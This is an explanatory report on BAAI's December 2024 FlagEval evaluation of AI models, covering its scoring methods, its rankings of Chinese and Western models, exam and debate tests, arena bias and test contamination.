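# BAAI's December 2024 FlagEval evaluation of more than 100 AI models

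## What did BAAI test, and how were the scores produced?

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) is a non-profit research institute in Beijing that runs FlagEval, a platform for testing AI models. In December 2024, it published FlagEval results for more than 100 Chinese and foreign models. These included open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and closed models, which users can reach only through the developer's own service. The models handled language, images, video and speech. BAAI also ran some special tests, including Chinese school exam papers and debates between models.

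BAAI also builds models, so it has some stake in the field it evaluates. It presented its own work on language, multimodal, robotic and biological models at its June 2024 conference, according to Synced's *AI Pioneers Gather at BAAI 2024* (2024).

FlagEval went online in June 2023. In July 2024, Chongqing Evening News (2024) reported that BAAI had built the platform with several university teams, arranged its tests along the stages of human cognitive development, and completed more than 1,000 evaluations on it. The article is mostly about how well ByteDance's Doubao model had done and reads like promotion, but its description of the platform is specific enough to be useful. On its GitHub page, BAAI lists more than 40 "capability dimensions", such as reasoning, mathematics and task-solving, and more than 20 benchmarks covering text, vision and audio.

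The December 2024 evaluation followed a round in May, which probably produced the report on 91 language models mentioned in Pandaily's *ByteDance's New Large Model, Doubao, Delivers Stellar Performance*, written soon after Doubao's launch on May 15. That report already included a separate ranking for open-ended answers in Chinese. The debates are newer, as BAAI ran trials of its debate platform in the third quarter of 2024. The platform combines expert reviews with user votes, according to Hugging Face's *Letting Large Models Debate*.

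### Five kinds of model

A chatbot's score and an image generator's score have very little in common because the two kinds of model do different tasks.

A language model takes text and returns text. A typical task is to solve a school mathematics problem or explain why a contract clause is unfair. A vision-language model takes images and text and answers in text. For example, it might be given a bar chart and asked which year had the highest sales. A text-to-image model produces an image from a written description, such as a red bicycle leaning on a blue door. A text-to-video model produces a video clip from the same sort of description, so it also has to keep the bicycle's appearance consistent from one frame to the next. A speech-language model takes audio, such as a recorded conversation, and answers a question about it.

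The methods differ mostly because many questions for the first two kinds have a known right answer, while almost none do for image and video generation. Many different pictures of a red bicycle, for example, would be acceptable.

### Questions with an answer key and questions without one

FlagEval uses two kinds of scoring. According to Chongqing Evening News, objective evaluation covers questions with standard answers, and subjective evaluation covers open-ended ones.

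In objective evaluation, evaluators send the model a set of questions with known answers, each with a fixed instruction. They then extract the answer from each reply, compare it with the key, and report the share the model got right. Extracting the answer is awkward because models rarely reply with just "C" or "42". Evaluators can tell the model to be brief, or search the reply for the right answer and ignore the rest.

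In subjective evaluation, a judge scores each reply or picture against a written rubric instead of an answer key. The score therefore depends on who the judge is, how the rubric is worded, and what happens when two judges disagree.

The two methods can rank the same models differently. In FlagEval's mid-June 2024 results, GPT-4 ranked first among closed models on objective questions with 76.11 points, and Doubao-Pro ranked second with 75.96. On subjective questions, Doubao-Pro was again second, but ahead of GPT-4. The 0.15-point gap on objective questions would amount to only one or two answers on a test of 1,000 equally weighted questions.

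The newspaper also reported that FlagEval relies on many original, non-public questions. Keeping them private is meant to prevent contamination, which occurs when test questions appear in a model's training data and inflate its score. It also means outsiders can't check whether the questions were fair.

### The software behind the multimodal scores

The fullest account of how BAAI tests models that deal with images and video is *FlagEvalMM*, a 2025 paper by He, Liu and colleagues on BAAI's own FlagEval team, named after the open-source program that runs the tests. The paper came out about half a year after the December 2024 evaluation and does not mention it, so applying its details to December is an inference. The inference seems fairly safe for the general design, because He and colleagues describe the program as part of the FlagEval platform and report that the team had by then evaluated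 hundreds of multimodal models. BAAI later used the same program for a leaderboard of models that control robots (BAAI, *FlagEval-Embodied Verse*). The inference is weaker for finer points, such as the exact list of datasets.

The main design decision was to split the work between an evaluation server, which holds the questions and does the scoring, and a "model runner", which operates the model being tested. The runner gets a list of available tasks from the server, requests the details of one, and then fetches its items one at a time, each with its text, image files and an identifying number. It passes each item to the model and sends the model's output back to the server.

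Older testing tools ran the model and the scoring in a single software environment. That causes trouble when the two need conflicting software, and it wastes hardware when the scoring itself needs a large model, as it does when one AI system judges another. Separating the runner from the server also lets the runner operate an open-weight model on local machines or call a closed one over the internet without changes to the server. The paper by He and colleagues lists ready-made connections to services from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Tencent and Alibaba.

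The runner can store each answer under a code computed from the question, the images and the settings. If an identical request comes up again, it returns the stored answer without calling the model, which saves money. But AI models often give different answers to the same question on different tries, and a rerun that uses stored answers won't show that variation.

### How vision-language models get a rank

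The paper's leaderboard scores vision-language models on eleven datasets. Nine are public academic datasets, and BAAI made the other two. The datasets cover general knowledge, mathematics, charts, visual perception, and reading text in images. Seven are in English only, two are in Chinese only, and BAAI's two are in both languages.

BAAI kept the public datasets' original instructions and scoring rules. If a new task has no instructions, the program defaults to "Answer the question using a single word or phrase."

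BAAI scored its own two datasets differently. One tests text recognition, and a reply counts as correct if it contains the answer that a human annotator wrote down. A reply that gives the right train ticket price in a full sentence is correct, and presumably so is one that lists three prices, if one of them is right. The other dataset consists of open-ended questions about images and uses subjective evaluation. He and colleagues mention the growing use of AI judges in the field, but here people marked each answer right or wrong, with no partial credit.

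BAAI then combines all these results into one ranking by averaging each model's ranks. A model that comes second on one measure and sixth on another has an average rank of 4. Ranks are used because raw scores are hard to compare across tests. A score of 50 may be excellent on a hard mathematics test and poor on an easy reading test. But ranks lose information about the size of a lead, since a tiny lead and a 20-point lead both count as one place. A model's average can also change when BAAI adds other models to the list, even if its own answers stay the same.

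The published averages also give English more weight than Chinese. For all twelve models in the paper's table, the overall figure matches a mean of seven rankings, five in English and two in Chinese. Claude 3.7 Sonnet has an average rank of 4.2 in English and 13.5 in Chinese, which gives it an overall figure of 6.9, ahead of GPT-4o at 8.1. If the two languages had counted equally, both models would have tied at 8.85, so their order depends on a weighting that most leaderboard readers never see. These results are from 2025, and the December 2024 evaluation may have weighted the languages differently.

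### How images and videos get a score

BAAI wrote 414 prompts to test image generation. For video generation, it used 148 prompts, including 100 it wrote and 48 from public sources. It scored the results using both software and people.

The software measures are themselves AI models. VQAScore uses a vision-language model to check whether a picture shows what its prompt describes, and the score is the probability that the model answers "yes". Q-Align rates technical and aesthetic quality. Its developers trained it on verbal grades such as "good" and "poor", which it converts into numbers. VideoScore was trained to imitate detailed human ratings of video clips.

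For images, three trained raters look at pictures that different models made from the same prompt, shown together in random order. Each rater independently scores every picture from 1 to 5 on how well it matches the prompt, on realism and on aesthetic quality. For prompt matching, a 1 means the picture doesn't reflect the description, a 3 means it contains most of the elements, and a 5 means it fits perfectly. For safety, the raters answer yes or no on whether the picture involves violence, pornography, drugs or antisocial themes. They finish one quality before starting the next, then repeat the whole process twice so that BAAI can check whether their standards are drifting.

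When the three raters disagree, BAAI averages their scores. He and colleagues describe no further step, such as a discussion or review by a senior judge. Averaging is reasonable for matters of taste, but a picture that all three raters found mediocre can get the same score as one they disagreed about.

The final ranking uses a weighted average of the human scores alone. The paper doesn't give the weights, but counting prompt matching for 50%, realism and aesthetics for 20% each, and safety for 10% reproduces the totals of all nine models in its results table to within 0.01 points. If all four scores counted equally, the open-weight model FLUX.1 schnell would move from fifth place to third, because its pictures looked good but followed the prompts less closely than those of any other model in the table.

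The percentages also look more precise than the ratings they are based on. For eight of the nine models, they fit an average rating over 112 prompts, rescaled so that 1 becomes 0 and 5 becomes 100. The table uses only a subset of prompts in English, since some of the models don't accept Chinese. If this is the conversion used, the gap of about 8 percentage points between the best and worst models on prompt matching is about a third of a point on the raters' 1-to-5 scale.

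BAAI's own results suggest that the software could not have replaced the human raters. He et al. report a correlation of 0.76 between VQAScore and the human scores for prompt matching, where 1 would be perfect agreement, and of only 0.59 between the automatic and human scores for aesthetics. Those figures presumably come from a larger set of results, because the correlation among the nine models in the table is much lower, at about 0.3 for prompt matching and roughly zero for aesthetics. The software may well be able to tell a bad image generator from a good one, but a leaderboard also has to rank the good ones, and the software seems to be of little help with that.

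### What carries over to December

The paper's image results may be close to the December ones, since all nine models in the image table were available by the end of 2024. The vision-language table is later, because it includes a version of Claude dated February 2025. The image rating procedure is therefore the part of the paper most likely to describe what BAAI did in December. It is less certain that BAAI used the listed vision-language datasets then.

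The paper does not cover speech, because FlagEvalMM handles text, images and video but not audio. It does not cover language models either, and for them the nearest guide is the mid-2024 description of standard answers, open questions and private test sets. BAAI's team has also built a separate system for ranking models, a site where people compare two models' outputs side by side. *FlagEval-Arena* (Zheng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) describes the site as aimed at a Chinese audience.

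Outsiders can partly check BAAI's multimodal scores, because the FlagEvalMM code is public, as are nine of its eleven vision-language datasets, with their instructions and scoring rules. The human ratings of images are harder to repeat, even with the rubric, because the raters saw each picture next to competing pictures. A new team would need three raters with similar taste, as well as the same prompts and pictures.

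## Which models came first, and how did Chinese and Western models compare?

None of the sources cited here gives the December 2024 rankings. The closest FlagEval ranking they contain is from June 2024 and covers only language models. BAAI scored those models in two ways, and the order of GPT-4 and its closest Chinese rival depended on the method. For images and video, the evidence comparing Chinese and Western models comes from other evaluators.

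### Two language rankings from June 2024

On questions with fixed answers, these were the top five closed models:

| Place | Model | Developer | Country | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-4 | OpenAI | US | 76.11 |
| 2 | Doubao-Pro | ByteDance | China | 75.96 |
| 3 | ERNIE 4.0 | Baidu | China | – |
| 4 | Baichuan3 | Baichuan AI | China | – |
| 5 | Moonshot-v1 | Moonshot AI | China | – |

Chongqing Evening News reported this order, with scores for the top two. Four of the five models are Chinese, but the list doesn't include GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released a month earlier, or any version of Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini. Either BAAI left them off this list or they did worse than Moonshot-v1.

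The second possibility is hard to believe, at least for Claude. That spring, researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing tested 14 language models and found that GPT-4 and Claude 3 led in several abilities, including coding and understanding meaning, according to the South China Morning Post. So the number of Chinese models near the top of BAAI's list probably depends a lot on which models the list included.

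Doubao-Pro ranked second on open-ended questions, ahead of GPT-4o and GPT-4.

The newspaper also reported some results by ability. On fixed-answer questions, Doubao-Pro ranked first for mathematics and for using knowledge. When judges marked open answers, it ranked in the top three for both. It also ranked in the top three for task-solving under either method. If the overall score combines abilities like these, GPT-4 must have outscored Doubao-Pro on others.

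So an American model narrowly won on questions with an answer key, and a Chinese model beat it where judges scored the answers. You would expect this if Chinese companies had become better at writing answers that Chinese readers like, while American companies were still better at getting difficult questions right. But the June results are weak evidence that American companies had this advantage, because GPT-4 led by only 0.15 points. 快科技's *千问、腾讯混元与Kimi并列第一，中文大模型最新榜单公布* (2026) reports that SuperCLUE, another Chinese evaluation, treats models less than one point apart as tied, which would make GPT-4's lead a tie.

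The judged result is more interesting, and there are a few ways to explain it.

### The language of the question

The simplest explanation is that Chinese models are better at Chinese. This fits the Tsinghua test, where Chinese models were behind in most abilities but did better on Chinese-language tasks.

Jiang, Li and Miao of the University of Hong Kong's business school found a similar split in their *Evaluation Report on the General Language Capabilities of Large Language Models*. Baidu's ERNIE Bot 4 did best in Chinese, while GPT-4 Turbo was clearly ahead in English.

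BAAI's own later results for vision-language models show a similar pattern. In the 2025 leaderboard by He and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked far lower in Chinese than in English. GPT-4o also ranked lower in Chinese, but by much less, with average ranks that work out to about 7 in English and between 10 and 11 in Chinese.

These ranks don't isolate the effect of language, because most of the English tests were not translations of the Chinese ones. Claude may have been worse at the particular tasks in the Chinese sets, such as reading Chinese characters in photographs. Still, its nine-place drop between languages is a good reason not to call any single model the best overall.

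If the language of the question explained everything, though, American models should fall behind on any test written in Chinese. They don't.

### Harder problems

In 2025, the Hong Kong group gave models olympiad problems in Chinese. *Evaluation of Olympiad Reasoning for Large Language Models in the Chinese Contexts*, by Jiang, Lu and colleagues, scored the answers on correctness, logical coherence and originality of method, then combined the three scores into a weighted total.

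American models took the first six places. GPT-5 in thinking mode scored 48, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro with 44, o3 with 39, Claude 4 Opus with 33, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini with 32 each. The best Chinese models, Alibaba's Qwen 3 in thinking mode and StepFun's Step R1-V-Mini, tied on 28.

The gap between Chinese and Western models was widest among the top models and was mostly in correctness. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both scored 48 for correctness, while Qwen 3 scored 29. For logical coherence, Step R1-V-Mini scored 33, the same as o4-mini and better than Gemini 2.5 Flash. So at least one Chinese model could set out an argument about as well as the smaller American models, though it got fewer answers right.

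These problems came from a bigger project. *Evaluation of Advanced AI Reasoning Capabilities in Chinese-Language Contexts*, by Jiang, Lu and colleagues, assessed 37 Chinese and American models released up to September 2025. OpenAI's GPT models also led on Chinese-language reasoning that combined text with images.

But the American lead seems to depend on how hard the problems are. When the same business school ran a more general reasoning test in Chinese, ByteDance's Doubao 1.5 Pro Thinking came first with 93, and GPT-5 was close behind. Scores in the nineties leave little room for a stronger model to pull ahead, so such a test may not show which of several good models is best.

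The 2024 mathematics results look more like those from the general test than those from the olympiad. Doubao-Pro came first in FlagEval. Chongqing Evening News also reported that Fudan University had tested 13 companies' products on that year's college entrance papers in mathematics. Doubao got the highest mark on one of the papers, ahead of GPT-4o, with 74.66% of the fixed-answer questions correct. The entrance papers are much easier than olympiad problems.

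Results for the models available at the end of 2024 are more mixed on OpenCompass, a leaderboard from the Shanghai AI Laboratory. It has eight scores for both the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the December 10 version of DeepSeek-V2.5. Claude was ahead on six, in one case by almost 11 points, and DeepSeek on the other two. This somewhat supports a Western lead on fixed-answer questions in general, but clearly not on all of them.

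Across more than one exam, Chinese models seem to have caught up with Western models on ordinary difficult questions but remained behind on the most difficult ones.

However, the olympiad evidence is from 2025 and covers only models released after BAAI's evaluation, so the gap in December 2024 may have been larger or smaller.

### What judges like

Judges may also have preferred Doubao-Pro's answers for reasons that had little to do with correctness or usefulness. When BAAI introduced its debate platform on Hugging Face, it warned that people who vote on models' answers "usually favor specific model generation styles or formats" over the content. It thought expert annotation would help.

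That warning was about public voting sites. FlagEval's judges work from a rubric, which should limit the problem but probably doesn't remove it. Two models might give the same correct advice about a tenancy dispute, one in a short paragraph and the other under neat headings with a polite closing line. A judge using a rubric that includes clarity could prefer either.

Judges' taste is also hard to separate from a model's skill in Chinese. A Chinese judge who marks down an answer because it reads like a translation from English is partly judging style, but stilted Chinese is a flaw in an answer written for Chinese readers. To test whether style explains Doubao-Pro's advantage, an editor could rewrite all the answers in the same style and the judges could score them again. If the advantage disappeared, style would be the likely cause.

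Of these explanations, the language of the question has the most evidence. Reasoning ability matters on the hardest problems, but it can't easily explain why Doubao-Pro overtook GPT-4 in June, given how well Doubao-Pro did in mathematics. The judges' taste may well have played a part, but the June scores give no way to measure it.

### Images and video

In the Hong Kong group's tests, Chinese models were competitive at understanding pictures when the questions were in Chinese. *Assessing Image Understanding Capabilities of Large Language Models in Chinese Contexts* ranked MiniMax's Hailuo AI (with web access) third, StepFun's Step-1V fourth, Google's Gemini fifth and Alibaba's Qwen-VL sixth.

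ByteDance launched a vision-language model on December 18, 2024, and described it as having "very strong content recognition ability" and excellent reasoning (Doubao, 2024). This is the company's own launch-day description, so it deserves less weight than an independent test.

Chinese models also did well at making pictures. Jiang, Wu and colleagues, in *Evaluation Report on the Image Generation Capabilities of AI Models*, tested 22 models on creating new images and revising existing ones. They singled out Dreamina and Doubao, both from ByteDance, and Baidu's ERNIE Bot for strong performance.

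AGI-Eval, a testing community that involves Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Tongji University, ranked text-to-video models in the same month as BAAI's evaluation. It scored them on picture quality, motion and how well the clips matched their descriptions. Chinese models took the first three places: PixVerse V3 with 0.5732, Kuaishou's Kling 1.5 with 0.5730 and MiniMax's Video-01 with 0.5642. OpenAI's Sora came fourth with 0.5610.

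Those gaps are tiny. AGI-Eval also tested Sora at a higher resolution, where it scored 0.5480, and the difference between Sora's two scores was larger than the gap between Sora and the winner. Kuaishou's newer Kling 1.6 scored 0.5433, well below the version it replaced. The ranking is decent evidence that Chinese video models had caught up with Sora, but it does little to show that any one of them was the best.

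### New versions and late arrivals

December 2024 was an awkward month to compare AI models because so many new ones came out. OpenAI released Sora on December 10, according to 刘 and 孙 (2025), who also mention Google's Gemini 2.0 and world-generating model Genie 2 among the year's advances. Google announced its video model Veo 2 the following week. DeepSeek-V3 came out after BAAI had published its results, so we can't tell from that month's ranking how it would have done.

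Updates to existing models also matter. Pandaily's *The Doubao Large Model Releases Technological Advancements in Various Fields* (2024) reports ByteDance's claim that the December 15 version of Doubao-pro was 32% better overall than the May version and matched GPT-4o. ByteDance also said the model outperformed GPT-4o in mathematics and specialist knowledge, at an eighth of the price. Even if the 32% figure is too high, the Doubao-pro that BAAI ranked in June was a different product from the one ByteDance was selling by Christmas.

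One of DeepSeek-V2.5's OpenCompass scores rose by 12 points between the September and December versions, and another fell by nearly 12. A table that listed both versions simply as "DeepSeek-V2.5" would be close to useless for some tasks.

### The comparison in late 2026

Arena, a site where people choose between two anonymous models' answers, turns those votes into Elo scores, a rating system borrowed from chess. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) gave these standings for August 3–9, 2026:

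| Ranking | Leader | Best Chinese model |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic), 1507 ±6 | Qwen3.8-Max (Alibaba), sixth, 1497 ±9 |
| Code | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic), 1553 ±9 | Kimi K3 Max (Moonshot AI), sixth, 1542 ±12 |
| Web front-end development | Claude Opus 5 Max (Anthropic), 1686 ±11 | Kimi K3 Max (Moonshot AI), second, 1675 ±12 |

In all three rankings, the margins of error overlap, and a 10-point lead means voters would prefer the leader only about 51% of the time. Votes don't always reveal weaknesses on longer tasks, though. A September version of Qwen3.8-Max timed out on 69% of SuperCLUE's agentic programming test, and 快科技 reported that Alibaba had fixed the problem in Qwen4-Max by November. In video, Chinese models are ahead. Pinggy's *AI video generation* (2026) reports that Alibaba's Wan 3.0 led the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis's ranking for video with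 audio on October 12, with 1,156 points. The scale fixes Kuaishou's Kling 3.0 at 1,000, a gap far larger than the margins of error in the text ranking. Utopai X, which is derived from a MiniMax model, came second, followed by ByteDance's Seedance 2.5 and MiniMax's own H3. OpenAI had shut down developers' access to Sora 2 in September.

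## What did the school exams, debates and other special tests show?

The sources cited here don't give BAAI's exam marks or its December debate placings, but other researchers have set models exams and made them debate. Their results suggest that both kinds of test are harder to interpret than they look. They look easy to interpret because schools and debating societies already use them to judge people. Most readers know roughly what it means for a pupil to score 90% in physics, while very few know what 76.11 points on FlagEval means.

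### Exam marks for pupils and for models

*GAOKAO-EVAL* (Lei, Liang and colleagues, 2024) used that year's gaokao, China's national college entrance exam, to test whether AI models with high scores can do the easy questions. A teacher can safely assume this of a pupil who scores 90% on a mathematics paper. The study came out in the same month as BAAI's evaluation.

The gaokao suits this purpose because its questions are new. Its writers spend two months each year in a sealed environment. Lei and colleagues tested only models released before the exam, so the questions could not have been in their training data. The models included OpenAI's GPT-4o, Alibaba's Qwen2-72B and Zhipu AI's GLM-4.

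As soon as the exam was over, the team collected the exam papers online, converted the formulas into text and gave the models the questions with no extra instructions. Fifty-four experienced gaokao examiners marked the open-ended answers without knowing that they came from AI. At least three teachers reviewed each question, and the final mark was the average of their marks. When the teachers' marks differed widely, the team had the answer marked again.

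To compare the models with people, Lei and colleagues used the Rasch model, a standard formula in educational testing. It gives the probability that a person of ability θ will correctly answer a question of difficulty b:

P(correct) = e^(θ − b) / (1 + e^(θ − b))

When a pupil's ability equals a question's difficulty, the probability of a correct answer is 50%. It is 73% when ability is one unit above difficulty, and 88% when it is two units above. So a pupil should do steadily worse as the questions get harder.

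The models didn't follow this pattern. Lei and colleagues report an R² of −0.23 for the formula's fit to the models' marks. An R² of 1 would mean the formula predicted the marks perfectly, 0 would mean it did no better than guessing the average mark for every question, and a negative value means it did worse than that. The models got similar marks on the first and last questions of a paper, although the last was harder, and very different marks on questions of about the same difficulty.

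A model could score above the class average on an exam and still fail questions that most pupils find easy, so comparing averages can hide those failures.

The study is less convincing about how far models differ from people, because it compared the models with a theoretical curve and not with real pupils' answers. The difficulty ratings also relied partly on AI models' judgments, although they agreed closely with those of human experts. Some models also couldn't process images. Mixtral, a text-only model from the French company Mistral, received only the text of questions that came with images, so it might fail an easy physics question because the diagram was missing, which would look like uneven ability.

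Lei and colleagues also measured difficulty by how much reasoning OpenAI's o1 model wrote out before answering. This measure explained more of the variation in marks, though still only about a tenth (R² = 0.10). The increase may mean that the questions that are hard for models differ from the ones that are hard for people.

### When teachers mark a model's answers

Some models made mistakes that a teacher would rarely see from a good pupil. One made errors in its working but still reached the right answer. Another invented a classical Chinese poem. A third, asked for a brief summary of a passage, copied out the whole passage.

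Answers like these, with a correct result but faulty working, are hard to mark. A teacher who gives credit for each step might take off most of the marks, while another might give more weight to the result.

It is difficult to tell how often this happened. Lei and colleagues report "inconsistent" scores in over 32% of cases and take this as a sign that teachers disagreed more about AI answers than about pupils' answers. But they count a score as inconsistent if it is more than one standard deviation from the model's average in that subject. In any normal distribution, about 32% of scores are that far from the average. The figure wouldn't change if every score were twice as far from the average, because the standard deviation would double too.

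The same problem affects the comparison between subjects. The rate reached 41% for politics and was often below 20% for physics. Teachers probably disagree more about politics essays than about physics calculations, but this measure can't show it.

Training on exam material also affects a model's marks. The team trained a model called WQX on gaokao material, and it scored about 85% on GaokaoBench, a set of past exam questions. WQX also improved on more general tests of mathematics and knowledge, which Lei and colleagues see as evidence that exam training builds broader skills. That may be true, but training a model on exam papers will probably raise its exam marks more than its usefulness.

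By 2026, the gaokao had become too easy to separate the best models by much. *广东高考放榜，大模型“高考全科”测评* (2026), from the Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报, reported how eight Chinese and American models did on that year's papers. Two teachers independently marked the open-ended answers without knowing which model had written them. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and iFlytek's Spark X2 tied for first in the physics track with 708 points out of 750. Those scores would have put both models among Guangdong's top candidates, whose exact results the province withholds.

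The essay marks were especially close, ranging from 53 out of 60 for GLM-5.2 to 57 for Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Max. Qwen lost three marks, one of them for its essay's length. The models varied more on the hardest mathematics problems, where some skipped steps or used methods from outside the syllabus. Either can lose marks even when the answer is right.

The newspaper's test had weaker protection against leaks than the 2024 study. It used the chatbots' web versions and papers that were already circulating online, so a chatbot with web search could have looked up the answers. Still, the best and worst essays were only four marks apart, so an exam ranking can measure very little.

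### How a FlagEval debate works

On BAAI's platform, FlagEval Debate, one model argues for a motion and another argues against it. Each model sees its opponent's arguments and has to respond to them. Experienced debaters then assess both models on logic, depth of argument and use of language, and audience members vote for the one they prefer. The debates can be in Chinese, English, Korean or Arabic.

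BAAI explained on Hugging Face why it preferred debates to a voting arena. Besides worrying that voters reward style, it argued that too many arena contests end in a draw, so a site needs a lot of votes to tell two models apart. It also pointed out that models in an arena answer the user separately, so neither has to defend its answer against a good objection.

Unlike an ordinary question, a debate tests whether a model can respond to an opponent's objections. Suppose a model argues that a city should ban cars from its centre, and its opponent asks how disabled residents would get to the shops. A model that has only learned the usual arguments for car-free streets may repeat them, while a better one will address the objection.

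In BAAI's trials in the third quarter of 2024, some models had trouble with the debate format. One motion was about a Dutch man who had fathered 1,000 children through sperm donation. A model on the affirmative side praised his generosity, then also wrote the negative side's speech, warning of family conflicts and legal disputes. Other models agreed with their opponents instead of rebutting them. BAAI reduced these problems by rewriting the instructions and changing how it presented the debate to the models, though each model still made its own kinds of mistakes.

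BAAI concluded that all the models in the trials could debate, although some small open-weight ones struggled to stay coherent and on topic. It also reported that debates quickly revealed differences between the models. After a few hundred matches, one anonymous model had clearly won more than the others, and another had lost more.

That is promising, but a few hundred matches isn't many. If 13 equally good models played 300 matches with no draws, each would play about 46 and win about 23 on average, but the luckiest would probably win about 29. A leader would need to win well over 29 before anyone could be confident it was the best.

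### Who prepared the models

BAAI listed 13 models that had taken part by November 2024. Their developers had tuned five of them for debating, and BAAI had set up the other eight.

| Who prepared the model | Chinese models | American models |
|---|---|---|
| Its developer | Step-2, ERNIE 4.0 Turbo, Doubao-pro, Hunyuan-Turbo, GLM-4-Plus | None |
| BAAI | Qwen2.5-72B, Yi-Lightning, DeepSeek-V2.5 | o1-preview, o1-mini, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet |

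This is a serious problem for comparing Chinese and American models. BAAI said that models debated significantly better after tuning, and a developer has more reason than BAAI to spend weeks improving its model. If Doubao-pro beat GPT-4o, part of the reason might be that ByteDance had tuned its model and OpenAI hadn't. BAAI offered free help to any developer that registered, so the imbalance wasn't necessarily BAAI's fault, but it would still affect the results.

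The imbalance has one useful consequence. If an American model or Yi-Lightning did well, its developer's coaching couldn't be the explanation.

### What it takes to win

The best evidence on what debates measure comes from *Pretraining on the Test Set Is No Longer All You Need* (Cao and Zhao, 2025), which used a different debate format from FlagEval's. Cao and Zhao took 50 questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test, and removed the wrong options. One model had to defend the official answer, while the other was told this answer was wrong and had to propose and defend an alternative.

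GPT-4o judged the debates. It saw the question and the debate but not the official answer. After at least two rounds, it could name a winner or ask for another round. If it had not named a winner after five rounds, the model defending the official answer won. Eleven models debated each other on every question, and each pair swapped sides, which made 5,500 debates.

The debate ranking was close to the ranking from asking the models the questions directly, and the correlation between the two works out to 0.89. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first on the questions and second in the debates, and DeepSeek-V3 did the reverse. GPT-4o, which was also a judge, fell from third on the questions to fifth in the debates, so it doesn't seem to have favoured itself much.

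Debates are still useful even though the two rankings are so similar, partly because memorised answers help less in them. Cao and Zhao trained a small Llama model on the test questions, and its accuracy rose from 50% to 82%. It then did worse in debates than before. The training may also have damaged its general ability to write an argument, but either way, having seen the answers didn't improve its debate results.

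However, the experiment also shows that a good debater can win with a wrong answer. When Mistral 7B, the weakest model, defended the official answer against DeepSeek-V3, it won only 10% of the time. Cao and Zhao rightly present this as evidence that debates can tell a strong model from a weak one, but it also means that DeepSeek-V3 usually persuaded the judge to reject the official answer. GPT-4o had got 72% of the same questions right when it answered them alone.

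This is a good reason to doubt that winning debates shows sound reasoning. DeepSeek-V3 probably reasoned better than Mistral 7B, since it answered more than twice as many questions correctly. But in those debates it used that ability to defend answers that were almost certainly wrong in most cases.

BAAI's expert judges may be harder to fool than GPT-4o, but its debate motions are often matters of opinion, so there is no official answer to check the judges' verdicts against. The experts also assess use of language, so a fluent speech can earn credit even if its argument is ordinary.

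A model that often gets the harder side could also lose more debates than it should. For example, it is probably easier to criticise a man for fathering 1,000 children than to defend him. Having each pair debate the same motion twice, with the sides reversed, would mostly fix this. BAAI doesn't say in its introduction to the platform whether it did this, or how it combined the experts' scores with the audience's votes. Cao and Zhao complain that existing debate tests, including FlagEval's, often lack standard procedures.

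### BAAI's own arena

When BAAI criticised arenas, it was running its own, FlagEval-Arena, which had opened in late September 2024. BAAI advertised it on Chinese social media to attract people from outside the AI industry. Zheng and colleagues looked at about 2,000 text prompts from these users and found that 68% were requests for information or explanations, 13% were writing tasks, and fewer than 2% were mathematics problems.

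The site also had fewer draws, which made up 15% of its votes compared with 36% in a sample from the best-known international arena. It lets voters choose between "better" and "much better", and Zheng and colleagues think these extra options are the most likely cause. If so, BAAI could avoid many draws by changing the voting buttons, without making the models debate.

In March 2025, OpenAI's o1-mini had the highest score for text, 1149, but its margin of error overlapped with those of Doubao-pro, Nanbeige2-Turbo and GLM-4-Plus. GPT-4o was ninth with 1070, and no version of Claude made the top ten. These rankings may reflect the questions more than the models' abilities, because most strong models can answer a question such as how to renew a passport, and voters then have to choose between them on some other basis.

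Formatting partly explains which answers won. Longer answers and answers with headings, lists and bold text tended to win, and the link with bold text was much stronger than on the international site, where there was almost none. When Zheng and colleagues adjusted the scores for length and formatting, the models moved closer together. Doubao-pro slipped from joint first to joint second and GPT-4o rose to joint third, which narrowed Doubao-pro's lead over GPT-4o. The adjustment may also have removed credit for some real quality, because the team noticed that well-formatted answers were often more thorough.

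## How far can the rankings be trusted?

FlagEval's rankings can usually separate strong models from weak ones, but they are much less reliable for choosing between two strong models, because a difference of one or two places can depend on luck or on who judged. Without the December placings, the best evidence comes from BAAI's earlier and later rankings and from other evaluators' tests of the same models.

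### Leaked questions

Contamination can happen by accident, when a developer collects web pages that include a test, but it can also be deliberate. A doctoral student cited in AIX财经's *大模型榜单，能不能信？* (2026), an article on whether leaderboards can be trusted, describes two deliberate methods. A developer can train its model on the real questions, perhaps with the numbers changed, or work out which skills the test covers and generate practice questions of the same kind.

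BAAI's private questions protect well against the first method but poorly against the second, because a company that knows FlagEval includes mathematics can drill its model on mathematics without seeing a FlagEval question. It's debatable whether that is cheating, since the model may become better at mathematics.

Private questions also become less private each time BAAI uses them. To test a closed model, BAAI has to send its questions to the developer's own service, and the developer could keep them. A question used in many FlagEval evaluations would have passed through many companies' systems.

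LLMEval, another evaluation project, has a good way to limit what a company can gain by saving test questions. It keeps a bank of 220,000 questions from sources such as university homework and exam papers, and draws 1,000 at random for each model. A developer's next model gets a different set. A company that saved every question from one test would have less than half a percent of the bank.

The risk was probably greater for vision-language models. Most of the datasets on BAAI's 2025 leaderboard were public, so developers could easily have trained on them by accident.

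### Judges and hand-picked models

The Chinese voters on BAAI's arena preferred long answers with plenty of bold text, and developers can exploit such preferences. According to AIX财经, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on LMArena, the best-known international arena, in April 2025. Meta had privately tested at least 27 variants and published only the best result. That variant was tuned for conversation and wrote long answers full of emojis. It fell to fifth when LMArena adjusted for style, and the version that developers could download ranked 32nd.

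BAAI's expert reviewers and written rubrics should make emojis less effective at raising a model's score. They can't help if a company submits a different model from the one its customers get. This is a concern for FlagEval Debate, where five Chinese developers tuned their own entries.

### How large a gap has to be

Suppose a model answers 400 of 500 questions correctly, or 80%. On another 500 questions of the same difficulty, it would probably get a slightly different score. The standard error measures the typical size of that luck:

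√(0.8 × 0.2 / 500) ≈ 0.018, or 1.8 points

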